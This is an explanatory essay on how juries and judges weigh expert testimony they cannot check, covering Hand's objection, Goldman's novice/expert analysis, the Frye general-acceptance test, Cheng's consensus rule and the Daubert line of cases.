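# How lay courts evaluate expert testimony they cannot check

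## The problem of judging an expert without the expertise

Expert testimony is evidence from a witness whom a court allows to testify because of special knowledge, skill or training. Courts use it when a case depends on something outside ordinary experience, such as whether a drug causes birth defects or why a bridge fell. The *trier of fact*, who decides what happened, is the jury or, in a trial without one, the judge. Neither usually has the training to check the expert's claims. *Expert Evidence* (Saks, 2023), a paper written for US appellate judges, traces the use of experts to 1345, when a court summoned surgeons to help determine whether a wound was fresh. It identifies an expert in a 1620 case as perhaps the first to testify before a jury.

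An ordinary witness reports what he or she saw or heard, and may add only everyday impressions, such as that a driver seemed drunk. An expert may give opinions, which are inferences from the expert's own or other people's observations. A doctor who first met the plaintiff after the lawsuit began may tell the jury what made the plaintiff ill. For eyewitnesses to a collision, a lawyer is limited to the people who saw it. Experts need not have seen it and are plentiful, as Saks points out, so a lawyer who dislikes one expert's answer can look for another, and can then shape the chosen expert's view of the case. British and American judges have complained about this since at least 1843, when Lord Campbell thought experts so biased toward their own side that their evidence deserved hardly any weight. Some scholars, including Frederick Schauer and Barbara Spellman, doubt that expert evidence differs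 enough from other evidence to need its own rules, but US courts treat it separately.

### From report to verdict

*Saunders v. Pool Shipping Co*, a US federal appeal from the 1950s, involved a typical dispute. The plaintiff had returned to work within a month of his injury, but he had a history of headaches and occasional dizziness and saw doctors several times in the following years. His expert blamed physical damage to the brain, relying mainly on two recent spinal taps that had shown a high level of protein. The defendant's experts diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia, which on their theory no injury could ever cause. They agreed that the protein count was significant but pointed out that conditions outside the brain could also raise it. They also thought that other tests, including an electroencephalogram and the Rorschach inkblot test, outweighed it. The appeals court conceded that these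 tests may have left the jury "in the clouds".

Suppose that the same claim, that an injury damaged this man's brain, came before a federal court today. The plaintiff, who offers the evidence, is called its *proponent*. Well before trial, his expert must sign a written report setting out every opinion, the reasons and data behind it, the expert's qualifications and fee, and the other cases in which the expert testified during the previous four years. The defendant's lawyers then take the expert's deposition, an interview under oath with a transcript and no judge in the room. They look for concessions, perhaps that an infection could also have raised the protein count. They also want the expert's answers on record so they can expose any change at trial.

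Next the defendant may ask the judge to keep the expert out. The judge decides *admissibility*, which is whether the trier of fact may hear a piece of evidence at all. Under Rule 702, the federal rule of evidence that governs expert testimony, the party offering the expert must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not that the expert is qualified, that the testimony will help the trier of fact, and that it rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. If the plaintiff has no other evidence of brain damage and the judge excludes his expert, the judge can give judgment for the defendant without a trial.

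Once the judge admits the testimony, the trier of fact decides its *weight*, or how much it counts. The plaintiff's lawyer questions the expert about the expert's credentials, the spinal taps and the opinion. The defendant's lawyer then cross-examines, asking about the fee, anything awkward in the deposition and other causes of a high protein count. The defendant's experts testify next and are cross-examined in the same way. Judges commonly then tell jurors that they may accept or reject an expert's opinion and should give it the weight they think it deserves, considering the expert's training, the reasons offered and the other evidence, but do not tell them how to compare different kinds of evidence, such as a protein count and an inkblot test.

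The jurors also learn the standard of proof. In most civil cases it is *preponderance of the evidence*, which means the plaintiff must show that his claim is more likely true than not. If the jurors find the opposing doctors equally convincing and nothing else favors the plaintiff, he loses. A jury can therefore return a verdict even when it cannot tell which doctor is right. Juries normally give no reasons, so an outsider cannot tell from the verdict whether the jurors followed the argument about spinal fluid or simply liked one doctor better.

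### Hand's objection

In 1901 Learned Hand, a young lawyer who later became one of the best-known judges in the United States, criticized the practice of having experts testify before a jury that lacks their skill. Writing in the *Harvard Law Review*, he accepted that courts should use expert knowledge but objected to this way of presenting it. Earlier courts had sometimes picked jurors who knew the trade in question, and sometimes called in skilled advisers whose opinion the court could adopt or ignore. By Hand's time, expert witnesses had replaced both methods. Hand thought the newer practice had survived by historical accident.

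Hand argued that when experts disagree, jurors must choose between two statements "each founded upon an experience confessedly foreign in kind to their ..." (quoted in Hans and Saks, 2018, *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*). The court calls experts because the jurors lack certain knowledge, but they would need that same knowledge to settle the disagreement. Hand concluded that only a tribunal of experts could make that choice.

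His difficulty remains when a judge replaces the jury. Hans and Saks find the same paradox in trials before a judge alone and in rulings on admissibility, and they quote a federal appeals judge who in 1995 called himself and his colleagues "certainly no match for any of the witnesses whose testimony we are reviewing". It doesn't help much if only one expert testifies. The jurors then have no disagreement to resolve, but they also have nobody to point out a mistake. Saks thinks such cases are worse than they look when one side has much easier access to a kind of expert than the other, because the other side's silence suggests that there is nothing to dispute.

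### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

A century later, the philosopher Goldman gave Hand's question its standard modern treatment in *Experts* (2001). He asks whether a novice can ever have good grounds for believing one expert over another while remaining a novice. A novice, in his sense, has no opinions in the field, or too little confidence in them to use them as a test, and will not have time to learn the subject before deciding. Most jurors fit this description. An expert, for Goldman, has many true beliefs in the field and the skill to apply them to new questions. Because reputation guarantees neither, he refers to *putative* experts throughout.

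Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a novice might have: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

The evidence a trial supplies most fully is the experts' arguments, but many of an expert's statements are *esoteric* in Goldman's sense, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. A juror can repeat that the protein count was high without being able to judge how far a high count supports a diagnosis of brain damage. Goldman suggests that the novice can instead watch how the experts answer each other. If one expert rebuts every point and the other repeatedly has no answer, the novice may infer that the first knows more and is therefore more likely to be right, without being able to check any of the rebuttals. He calls this indirect justification because the novice infers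 the expert's competence from the performance, and only then draws a conclusion about the disputed claim. Goldman concedes that an apparent rebuttal may be a bad one. Quick and smooth answers may reflect mastery of the subject or hours of rehearsal with a lawyer.

Agreement from other experts looks sturdier. If nine neurologists out of ten side with the plaintiff's doctor, surely that counts for something? Goldman shows with a little probability theory that it may count for almost nothing. Let H be the disputed claim and let X be an expert who believes it. X's belief should move a novice according to a ratio:

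P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)

Suppose that X believes claims of this kind 80% of the time when they are true and 20% of the time when they are false. (The numbers are only an illustration.) The ratio is 4, and a novice who began at even odds should now think H 80% likely. Now a second expert, Y, agrees. The novice should multiply the first ratio by another:

P(Y believes H, if X believes H and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, if X believes H and H is false)

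If Y is as reliable as X and reached the view separately, this second ratio is also 4, the product is 16, and the probability of H rises to about 94%. But if Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, Y is certain to agree with X whether H is true or false. The second ratio is then 1, and the probability stays at 80% however many such disciples agree.

Y's agreement with X adds no evidence if Y is equally likely to agree whether X's claim is true or false, even though Y may agree only 40% of the time. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. For Y's agreement to count, Y must have had some chance of catching X's error, either by running a separate experiment or by examining X's reasons critically and looking for objections that X had missed. This requires only some independence from X, not full independence. A small group can therefore outweigh a large one if its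 members are more reliable or think more independently.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows of no connection between two experts may presume there is none, and so may give weight to the number of experts who agree. Goldman answered that people in the same field very commonly take their views from the same teachers and authorities, and that novices can know this. The history of fire investigation supports his caution. For decades, investigators relied on nearly two dozen supposed signs of arson, and a juror who polled them would have found that they agreed. Saks recounts that when researchers finally tested them, the signs did not distinguish set fires from accidental ones.

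Counting experts poses a further problem in court, which follows from Goldman's formula. The lawyers choose which experts the jury sees. If the plaintiff's lawyer could have found a willing neurologist whether or not the injury damaged the man's brain, then the mere fact that a neurologist testifies for the plaintiff has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Even the testimony of three neurologists may reflect the plaintiff's budget more than the condition of his brain. The jurors do not learn how many other experts the lawyer consulted but did not call.

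Appraisals by third parties include degrees, licences, posts and the opinions of colleagues. Goldman treats them as a disguised form of agreement, since an institution certifies people who have mastered the methods and accepted the basic propositions that its own members think correct. Credentials are therefore only about as reliable as the certifiers' knowledge. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had high credentials and doubtful expertise, a troubling claim for a case like *Saunders*. Credentials also do little to help a court choose between opposing experts, because both sides can afford to hire well-credentialed ones.

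A novice can often find out something about experts' interests and biases. Goldman thinks that a novice who knows only that one of two experts has a reason to distort the truth should trust the other. His example is a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The figures do not establish that the company studies were wrong, since companies may choose more promising drugs to study, but a reader who cannot judge either set has a reason to discount the company studies. This kind of evidence fails when both experts have an interest, as two paid witnesses usually do. It also fails when a whole discipline shares a bias. For example, practitioners who depend on outside funding may all habitually exaggerate what their methods can do, and a novice who asks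 others in the field for a second opinion will hear the same exaggeration.

Goldman thinks track records are perhaps the best evidence a novice can have. Novices who cannot judge an expert's present answer can still judge some past ones, he argues, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and open to everybody later. Few people can now work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. Similarly, a car owner who could not have diagnosed a fault can tell that the car runs again. If someone is repeatedly right on questions with a great many possible answers, luck is a poor explanation. Novices can then also trust the people whom such experts train and recommend, which is how credentials can come to deserve trust.

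Jurors rarely get evidence of an expert's track record. Goldman observes that a juror in a civil trial cannot investigate the witnesses' past performance. The expert's report lists earlier cases, but the list shows only how often the expert testified, not how often the expert was right. For many courtroom questions, no record of accuracy could exist. No later event will show everyone whether a man's illness came from an injury or would have come anyway, so a doctor can give such opinions for thirty years without anyone ever checking how many were right.

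### Can indirect evidence justify a verdict?

*Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* (Brewer, 1998), published three years before Goldman's paper, reached a much harsher conclusion about the same problem. Brewer begins with a thought experiment in which two groups of mathematicians disagree about whether Andrew Wiles really proved Fermat's Last Theorem. To settle it, someone assembles twelve non-mathematicians, lets them hear from both groups and takes their verdict. Nobody who cared about the truth would choose this procedure, and Brewer thinks US courts use one disturbingly close to it.

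Brewer argues that a person must understand the aims and methods of science to choose between competing scientific experts on grounds that bear on who is right. Most judges and jurors lack that understanding, he says, so they go by credentials, reputation and demeanor. On his account, a choice on those grounds is *epistemically arbitrary*, meaning that it may happen to be correct but the chooser has no adequate reason to think so. A verdict that depends on such a choice is also epistemically arbitrary, and it lacks legal justification because legal systems are committed to reasoned decisions. Brewer calls the norm it violates intellectual due process. He directs the argument at cases in which the scientific testimony, taken as a whole, leaves the disputed question open to a layperson.

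Goldman's paper contains a reply to Brewer's argument, although he aimed it at another philosopher, John Hardwig, who had described a layperson's trust in experts as blind. A novice usually lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion but may have other reasons to think that the expert's are good, or better than the rival's. A patient who knows that a surgeon's last two hundred patients recovered has an excellent reason to trust her, even if he understands none of her explanation. The reply seems right against Brewer's argument as a general claim about laypeople. Credentials are not arbitrary signs if the novice has grounds for thinking that the institution behind them produces people who get things right.

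The reply is much weaker as a defence of actual trials. It works when the novice has good indirect evidence, but jurors are least likely to receive the kinds Goldman rates highest, track records and agreement among independent minds. Although they see a great deal of how experts perform on the stand, Goldman accepts Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it, as litigants do. Goldman calls his conclusion mixed. The two positions are more compatible than their tone suggests. Goldman shows that a layperson's choice between experts *can* be justified, and Brewer gives good reason to think that in many trials it is not.

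The standard of proof complicates matters further, because a juror under the preponderance standard needs only to get past even odds. A faint indirect clue, such as one expert's failure to answer an obvious objection, might be enough. Whether such a verdict would satisfy intellectual due process depends on how much better than chance a reasoned decision has to be, which Goldman's analysis does not settle.

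Later writers are similarly divided. Ribeiro, in *No Need to Toss a Coin*, rejects the sceptical conclusion but argues that no single criterion or set of criteria will settle every conflict between experts, because different kinds of testimony are reliable for different reasons. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) accepts that Goldman had good reason to have novices assess the people testifying instead of the issue, but recommends giving up the problem he set. Cheng (2022), in *The Consensus Rule*, agrees with Brewer about what laypeople cannot do, and concludes that courts should stop asking judges and jurors to make expert judgments.

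Another solution, which Goldman excludes by definition, is for the novice to learn the subject. In 1993, Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller distinguished between using an expert to educate jurors, so that they understand the matter and reason about it themselves, and asking jurors to defer, adopting the expert's conclusion because the expert holds it. Where education succeeds, it answers Brewer's objection, since the jurors decide for reasons they understand. Allen argued for education in *Expertise and the Daubert Decision* (1994). He conceded that some cases might require months of instruction, but thought it hard to find one in which instruction would be impossible. He questioned why science should be treated differently from other subjects, since some nonscientific disputes also take months to explain, and courts insist that the parties explain them and never let jurors defer to an outsider.

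Courts can't fully solve this problem by teaching jurors the subject, partly because there is too little time. Goldman's novice has to decide before he can become an expert, and few courts would give jurors a medical education for one lawsuit. The experts who would teach them also disagree. In the *Saunders* dispute, an expert could probably teach a jury in an afternoon what raises the protein in spinal fluid. But judging how much weight to give the protein count alongside the other tests takes experience that doctors acquire over years, and the jurors would have heard opposite answers from the two sides' experts. Teaching jurors reduces how much they have to defer, by an amount that varies from case to case, but Hand's question remains wherever they still have to defer.

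Legal systems have dealt with this problem in four main ways. In the first, the court accepts a technique if the relevant specialists generally accept it. In the second, the judge examines the expert's method and keeps unreliable testimony from the jury. In the third, the parties challenge each other's experts through cross-examination, and the jury decides whom to believe. In the fourth, the court chooses the expert itself.

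## First view: ask whether the scientific field accepts it

A court can avoid Hand's objection by letting specialists judge a technique and then finding out what they decided. US courts took this approach from *Frye v. United States* (1923), a two-page opinion by the Court of Appeals of the District of Columbia in a murder case.

In November 1920 someone shot and killed Dr. R. W. Brown, the president of an insurance company, at his home in Washington. The following summer the police caught James Frye forging a signature on a government check, and he confessed to shooting Brown in a quarrel over the price of a prescription. He later took the confession back and, according to *Frye's Backstory* (2014), a history of the case, told his lawyers he had confessed because he planned to share the reward money with a detective. His alibi failed, and the lawyers turned to William Moulton Marston, a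 psychologist who claimed to detect lies from blood pressure. Marston tested Frye in jail and concluded that the confession was false.

Marston's theory was that lying, unlike telling the truth, takes effort, and that this effort raises systolic blood pressure, the higher figure in a reading. A truthful but frightened person's pressure would start high and fall as the questioning went on, while a liar's would rise as the questions approached the lie. The trial judge would not let Marston testify about his results or repeat the test in front of the jury, and the jury convicted Frye of second-degree murder.

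On appeal, Frye's lawyers argued that experts may testify whenever a subject lies outside common experience. Justice Van Orsdel, writing for the court, required more. He thought it hard to say when a scientific principle passes from the experimental stage to the demonstrable one, but held that it must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". He found that the deception test had not yet gained such acceptance among physiologists and psychologists, but cited no precedent for the requirement and no evidence of what these scientists thought of the test. The Maryland Court of Appeals recounted in *Stanley Rochkind v. Starlena Stevenson* (2020) that, over the next half-century, almost every US court that considered the matter adopted *general acceptance*, also called the Frye test, as its standard for scientific evidence.

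### Applying the test

A judge applying the test identifies the technique and its field, then finds out whether that field accepts it. In Frye's case, the court found that physiologists and psychologists had not accepted the blood pressure test.

Courts can find it harder than Van Orsdel did to identify the technique that scientists must accept. In a 2009 Maryland case, an expert used accepted data and methods to argue that childhood vaccines could cause autism. The state's high court excluded the opinion because scientists did not accept the reasoning that led from the data to the conclusion. In 2018, Florida's Supreme Court held that testimony about the medical cause of a disease was not new or novel and so did not have to pass the Frye test, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *Florida Supreme Court Rebuffs Legislature’s Mandate to Adopt Daubert Standard* (2018). The same kind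 of opinion could therefore face a strict test in one state and none in another, although both states said they followed Frye.

The proponent has to prove acceptance. In *State v. Michael Olenowski* (2023), the New Jersey Supreme Court listed three ways of doing so: expert testimony, authoritative scientific and legal writings, and earlier judicial decisions. The field need not be unanimous, since almost every discovery has detractors. But New Jersey's judges also asked for a long record of controlled and validated experience with the technique, not just a count of supporters. This requires judges to consider reliability, which the test was supposed to leave to the field. For very familiar techniques, such as blood tests, a Maryland judge could take acceptance as given without hearing evidence.

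The test doesn't help the jury when two opposing experts both use accepted techniques. In *Saunders*, a judge applying Frye would presumably have admitted the spinal tap evidence, and the jury would still have had to decide what the protein count meant.

### Why acceptance is easier to judge than truth

The best argument for the test is that it gives a lay court a question it can answer. A judge who does not know whether blood pressure tracks deception can still look in physiology textbooks, ask which laboratories use the technique, and look for published criticism. Courts deal every day with such questions about what people have written and done.

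A field's acceptance is also harder for a lawyer to arrange than a witness's opinion, because the parties choose their own witnesses. Scientists who adopted a technique before the lawsuit began did not know which side it would help.

The test should also produce consistent rulings. If admissibility depends on whether a field accepts a technique, two judges who consider the same technique in the same year ought to reach the same answer, and the second can rely on the first's ruling. Starlena Stevenson, the plaintiff in the Maryland case, asked the court to keep Frye, arguing that a more flexible standard would produce inconsistent results and turn judges into arbiters of scientific knowledge. The Maryland Court of Appeals conceded that some inconsistency was inevitable.

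In practice, the gain in consistency seems to have been modest. The New Jersey Supreme Court cited scholars who had found that Frye did not lead to uniform or predictable rulings. Relying on earlier decisions also carries a risk, which the federal judge Paul Grimm described in 2002. One court rules that a field accepts a technique, other courts follow, and soon a body of case law supports that ruling although nobody has examined the technique closely in a contested hearing.

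### Cheng's consensus rule

Under Frye, specialists' opinion decides only whether the jury hears the evidence. Cheng's consensus rule would have jurors defer to that opinion on the scientific question itself. In a lawsuit over a drug's alleged harm, jurors now decide whether drug A causes disease X. Under Cheng's rule, they would decide whether the scientific community believes that it does. The parties could still call their own experts, but the judge would no longer act as *gatekeeper*, screening expert testimony for reliability before the jury hears it.

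Cheng's main reason is that jurors lack time. They may not need ten thousand hours to make sense of a scientific dispute, he writes, but they surely need more than ten. He worries even more about people, including judges, who learn a little and overestimate what they know. His example is *Rosen v. Ciba-Geigy*, in which Harry Fozzard, a former chief of cardiology at the University of Chicago, was ready to testify that a nicotine patch had contributed to a heart attack. The trial court excluded his testimony, and a federal appeals court agreed in an opinion by Richard Posner, a former law professor at the same university. Cheng finds it bizarre that a law professor should correct a medical professor on medicine, and asks whether anyone would let Fozzard review Posner's legal reasoning.

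The example works better as a criticism of judges than as support for the consensus rule. Fozzard was one cardiologist testifying for one side. Under Cheng's rule, his eminence would not have settled anything, because the court would have asked what cardiologists in general believed.

Cheng expects critics to call his rule an abdication by the courts. He answers that deference to people who know more is unavoidable and that the law already defers in some areas. In medical malpractice cases, for instance, jurors defer to the profession's standard of care rather than work out for themselves how a competent surgeon should operate.

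The sociologist Robert Evans separates Cheng's claim that courts should ask what experts believe, instead of what is true, from his claim that laypeople can reliably determine what experts believe. Evans would keep a pretrial hearing, at which the judge would use evidence of consensus to decide which experts may testify and how much weight their testimony should get. Caudill, Collins and Evans (2024), in *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise*, praise Cheng's critique as one of the most constructive and also want a reformed admissibility hearing. Cheng draws heavily on Collins and Evans's work on expertise, so these critics share his starting point and differ from him mainly over what the judge should do.

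Their amendment addresses a weakness. With no hearing, a party could call a fringe scientist who swears that most of his colleagues agree with him. The other side's expert would swear the opposite, and the jurors would again have to choose between two experts, this time about the state of scientific opinion. That choice would be easier because they could look at review articles and the positions of professional bodies, but they would still need to know which reviews and bodies mattered.

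The legal blog Schachtman Law, in *Consenus is Not Science* (2023), objects to using consensus as a test. It quotes the novelist Michael Crichton, who said that the greatest scientists were great because they broke with the consensus, and argues that consensus is at best a proxy for valid reasoning from good evidence. That is true, but a court has to decide a case using what is known at the time, and a jury cannot identify the rare dissenter who will turn out to be right. The blog also accepts that when an expert contradicts a consensus, this raises serious questions about how he reached his opinion.

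A narrower criticism from the blog Schachtman Law is more serious. Many researchers call a result statistically significant only if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Cheng, who has a doctorate in statistics, wrote that statisticians now think this threshold distorts more than it helps, and cited a 2016 statement by the American Statistical Association. The blog replies that the statement did not say this, and that a committee appointed by the association's president made that clear in 2021. Whoever is right, two well-informed readers disagree about what statisticians believe even though the profession published a statement on the subject, and jurors will often have less information than these readers did.

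### When there is no consensus to find

When specialists are divided or have not studied the question, the proponent loses under Frye because he has to prove acceptance. Cheng's question seems to lead to the same result, since the answer is no if no community believes that the drug causes the disease. This at least gives courts a clear rule, but it means that the injured person loses when the science is uncertain.

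Asking whether the field accepts a claim may also set the standard of proof too high. Scientists often decline to say that a chemical causes a disease until they are quite sure. Suppose most toxicologists think a link is 60% likely but would say that nobody has established it. A plaintiff who needs only to show that the link is more likely than not should win on that point, but a juror who asks whether the community believes in the link might well answer no. Cheng similarly criticizes courts that insist on statistical significance, which he thinks fits badly with the preponderance standard. His own question would have to avoid the same fault, perhaps by asking what scientists think is probable.

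The rule also fits some factual questions better than others. Scientists can have a view on *general causation*, which is whether an exposure can cause a disease, but not on what caused the disease in most individual plaintiffs. Stevenson had lived for 15 months of her early childhood in a Baltimore house with flaking lead paint, and a pediatrician testified that lead had caused her attention problems. The pediatrician relied on a federal review of research on lead and children, which could show what researchers thought about lead in general. But no scientific community had considered whether lead had caused Stevenson's problems, and she also had several psychiatric diagnoses and a family history of learning disabilities.

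### New science and old mistakes

Alaska's Supreme Court called the Frye test "both unduly restrictive and unduly permissive". It is too restrictive because good work takes time to win acceptance. New Jersey's judges faced this problem early, in lawsuits over toxic substances, where the plaintiff may be among the first people to get sick and the research may be only a few years old. In 1991 they decided that a theory of causation without general acceptance could still go to the jury if it rested on sound methods and the kind of data that scientists in the field use.

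Defenders can reply that a delay is often worth it, and Frye's own case supports them. Around the time of the trial, John Larson, a pioneer of police lie detection, wrote to Marston about people who had lied without any noticeable change in blood pressure. *Frye's Backstory* reports that decades after the decision, 29 states still excluded polygraph results entirely. Courts can also admit a technique they once rejected, after specialists have tested it. But if the field accepts a plaintiff's expert's theory five years after her case, she will probably not get a second trial.

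The test is too permissive when a field accepts something that does not work. In comparative bullet-lead analysis, for example, examiners measured the chemical composition of bullets to decide whether they came from the same vat of lead. The method had been widely used for about forty years when Maryland's high court excluded it in 2006 because scientists did not accept several of its assumptions. The court caught the mistake under Frye, but only because it looked past the method's long use and allowed a challenge to an old technique. Many courts had applied the test only to new ones.

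### Which field?

The bullet-lead ruling also depended on whose acceptance the court counted. A judge who looked only at the examiners who used the method would have found that they had accepted it for forty years.

Bite-mark comparison divides practitioners from research scientists in the same way. Forensic dentists who matched marks on skin to a suspect's teeth vouched for the method, and many courts let them testify. In 2009 *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, a report by a National Academies committee, found no scientific basis for using a bite mark to single out one person from everyone else. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, a 2016 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, concluded that the method was far from scientifically valid and that examiners could not even agree consistently on whether an injury was a human bite. A judge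 who asks the forensic dentists will probably admit testimony that a judge who asks the scientists will exclude.

Goldman's formula explains why practitioners' acceptance of a technique may be weak evidence that it works. People who doubt a technique rarely make a career of it, and people who make a career of it have reasons to keep believing in it. Suppose that 95% of practitioners would accept a technique that works, and 90% would accept one that doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so a court learns almost nothing from their near-unanimity. The obvious remedy is to include scientists from neighbouring fields who understand the method and do not depend on it for a living.

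*Olenowski* shows why that remedy can fail. The prosecution relied on a police officer trained as a drug recognition expert. These officers use a twelve-step protocol to decide whether a driver is impaired and by what type of drug. The steps include eye examinations, checks of pulse and other vital signs, divided-attention tests, and questioning. The New Jersey Supreme Court appointed a retired judge, Joseph Lisa, to find out whether the relevant scientific community accepted the protocol. Lisa heard 16 witnesses over 42 days and wrote a 332-page report.

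Lisa found that the people who knew the protocol best were police officers, the program's coordinators and traffic safety engineers, and that they were not scientists. Most doctors and toxicologists, who were scientists, had never heard of it. A court would surely have found acceptance if it looked to the first group, but almost no opinion if it looked to doctors and toxicologists. Lisa chose medicine and toxicology as the relevant fields. He reasoned that doctors and toxicologists had accepted the protocol by implication, because it largely copied the way they themselves recognize the effects of drugs.

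Lisa's solution is sensible, but it goes beyond reporting what a field believes. He had to judge for himself, with the help of medical witnesses, whether the police protocol was similar enough to medical practice, the kind of technical comparison the test was meant to spare him. The length of the hearing also weakens the claim that acceptance is easy to establish, although the court had also asked him to examine the reliability of each step. The two sides argued at length about how often officers wrongly reported impairment in people with no drugs in their system, although such error rates were not directly at issue under Frye. The public defender put the rate between 20% and 78%, and Lisa found the claim of a high rate wholly unsupported.

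### Which states still use it

Federal courts stopped using the *Frye* test in 1993, when the US Supreme Court held in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* that the Federal Rules of Evidence had displaced it. The Court told judges to examine an expert's method directly, with general acceptance as one factor among several. Most states followed. The Maryland Court of Appeals cited a 2017 count of 38 jurisdictions that had adopted *Daubert* or found its factors persuasive.

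Florida's legislature replaced *Frye* with *Daubert* in 2013. The state's Supreme Court struck that law down in 2018, restoring *Frye*, but adopted *Daubert* itself in 2019. Justice Jorge Labarga, who dissented, still thought *Frye* was the better test of reliability.

Maryland's highest court abandoned *Frye* for *Daubert* in 2020 by four votes to three. Maryland judges had been adding *Daubert*'s ideas to *Frye* for years, so a trial judge might have to assess the same expert's method twice, once under the general acceptance test and once under the state's own evidence rule. The majority also thought general acceptance was too poor a guide to reliability to be used alone. It sent Stevenson's case, which had already been through four trials, back for a hearing under the new standard. The dissenters wanted a committee to first study how the change would affect Black litigants and poor litigants.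 The majority took the concern seriously but pointed to other research, co-written by Cheng, that had found no practical difference between the two tests.

New Jersey had already moved to a *Daubert*-style approach in civil cases, and in February 2023 its Supreme Court extended it to criminal ones. The court cited the trouble over which field was relevant in *Olenowski* and the neglect of error rates. The prosecution and the public defender both supported the change. *NJ Supreme Court Establishes New Standards for Drug Recognition Experts*, by the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck, reports that in November the court applied the new standard to drug recognition officers' testimony and still found it reliable enough to admit, with limits.

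As of March 2026, the Wikipedia article *Frye standard* listed six states that still followed the test: California, Illinois, Minnesota, New York, Pennsylvania and Washington. Counts vary because some states combine *Frye* and *Daubert*. LexVisio's *The States of Daubert After Florida* (2019) gave the same list without California, which it classed as using a modified version of *Daubert*. Both lists include some of the country's most populous states.

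## Second view: have the judge examine the method

A judge can also examine how an expert reached an opinion and keep the opinion from the jury if the reasoning was unsound. Federal courts have done this since *Daubert* replaced the Frye test in 1993.

### The Bendectin case

Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller had serious birth defects. Their mothers had taken Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and the families sued its maker, Merrell Dow. The company's expert had reviewed more than thirty published studies, covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that Bendectin caused malformations. The families replied with eight experts, who relied on test-tube and animal experiments, the drug's chemical resemblance to substances that do cause birth defects, and new analyses of the data from the published human studies.

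The company won in the lower courts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied *Frye* and rejected the new analyses because they hadn't been published or peer-reviewed. The Supreme Court told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider. Justice Harry Blackmun observed that the Federal Rules of Evidence, which took effect in 1975, never mentioned general acceptance. But Rule 702 did refer to "scientific knowledge." He read "scientific" to imply the methods and procedures of science, and "knowledge" to imply more than belief or speculation. The judge therefore had to make sure that the testimony was reliable. The testimony also had to bear on the question in dispute, a requirement Blackmun called fit. He wrote that expert knowledge of the phases of the moon may help a jury decide whether a certain night was dark, but it won't help them decide whether someone behaved irrationally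 that night unless there is good evidence of a link.

Blackmun suggested several questions for the judge. With Marston's blood pressure test, the judge could ask whether the theory can be tested and has been, perhaps by measuring people told to lie, and whether other scientists have reviewed the work and a journal has published it. The judge could also ask how often the test labels a truthful person a liar, whether fixed standards govern how examiners use it, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it. Blackmun called the inquiry flexible and did not say how many good answers an expert needed. He also told judges to evaluate the expert's method, not its conclusions, and trusted cross-examination and opposing evidence to expose weak testimony that got through.

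Chief Justice William Rehnquist agreed that *Frye* was no longer the law but objected to the rest of the opinion. He said he did not know what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on its falsifiability, and he suspected that some federal judges would not know either. He feared that the Court was turning them into amateur scientists.

In 1995 the Ninth Circuit excluded the families' experts again, in the opinion in which a judge admitted that he and his colleagues were no match for the witnesses. One question the court could answer without any science was whether the experts had done their research independently of the lawsuit. None of them claimed to have studied Bendectin's effect on limb defects before a lawyer hired them.

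### Joiner and Kumho Tire

The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997). Robert Joiner, an electrician for a city in Georgia, often had to put his hands and arms into the fluid in electrical transformers. Some of it contained PCBs, industrial chemicals that Congress largely banned in 1978. He developed lung cancer, and although he had smoked for about eight years, his experts testified that PCBs had promoted the disease. They cited experiments in which infant mice injected with massive doses developed a different type of cancer. They also cited four studies of people. The first found no grounds for linking the extra lung cancer deaths at an Italian factory to exposure there. The second found an increase that was not statistically significant, the third did not mention PCBs, and the people in the fourth had also swallowed toxic rice oil.

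The trial judge excluded the experts. An appeals court reversed her, saying it would review rulings that excluded experts especially strictly. It also said she should have decided only whether the testimony was reliable and left the jury to decide whether it was correct. The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that appeal judges must review all rulings on whether to admit experts for *abuse of discretion*, which means they may overturn a ruling only if it is manifestly wrong, even when the ruling ends the case. The Court added that methods and conclusions are not entirely separate. A judge may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered", and need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's word.

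Justice John Paul Stevens dissented from this second part. Joiner's experts had drawn their conclusion from all the studies together, as the Environmental Protection Agency does when it assesses risks, while the trial judge had taken the studies one at a time and found each insufficient. Stevens thought *Daubert* was meant to exclude witnesses like a phrenologist who uses the shape of a defendant's skull to predict that he will be dangerous. He also pointed out that the Court had not said that *admitting* Joiner's experts would have been wrong. Under the Court's standard, two judges can therefore make opposite rulings on the same expert and an appeals court can uphold both, so the second view may produce less consistent rulings than it seems to promise.

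In *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the judge's duty to experts who are not scientists. A tire on Patrick Carmichael's vehicle blew out, and the vehicle overturned, killing a passenger. The plaintiffs' expert, Dennis Carlson, examined the tire by eye and touch. He reasoned that if a tire showed fewer than two of four signs of misuse, a defect had probably caused the failure. This tire was old and partly bald, and Carlson found traces of the signs but judged them too slight to count. The Court accepted that an expert can learn much by looking at tires. It upheld the exclusion of his testimony because it saw no evidence that others in the industry used his two-out-of-four test or drew such fine distinctions.

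The Supreme Court explained that gatekeeping is meant to ensure that experts show "the same level of intellectual rigor" in court that people in their field show at work. Judges should use the *Daubert* questions where these are reasonable measures of reliability, and may use other questions where they are not.

### What Rule 702 now requires

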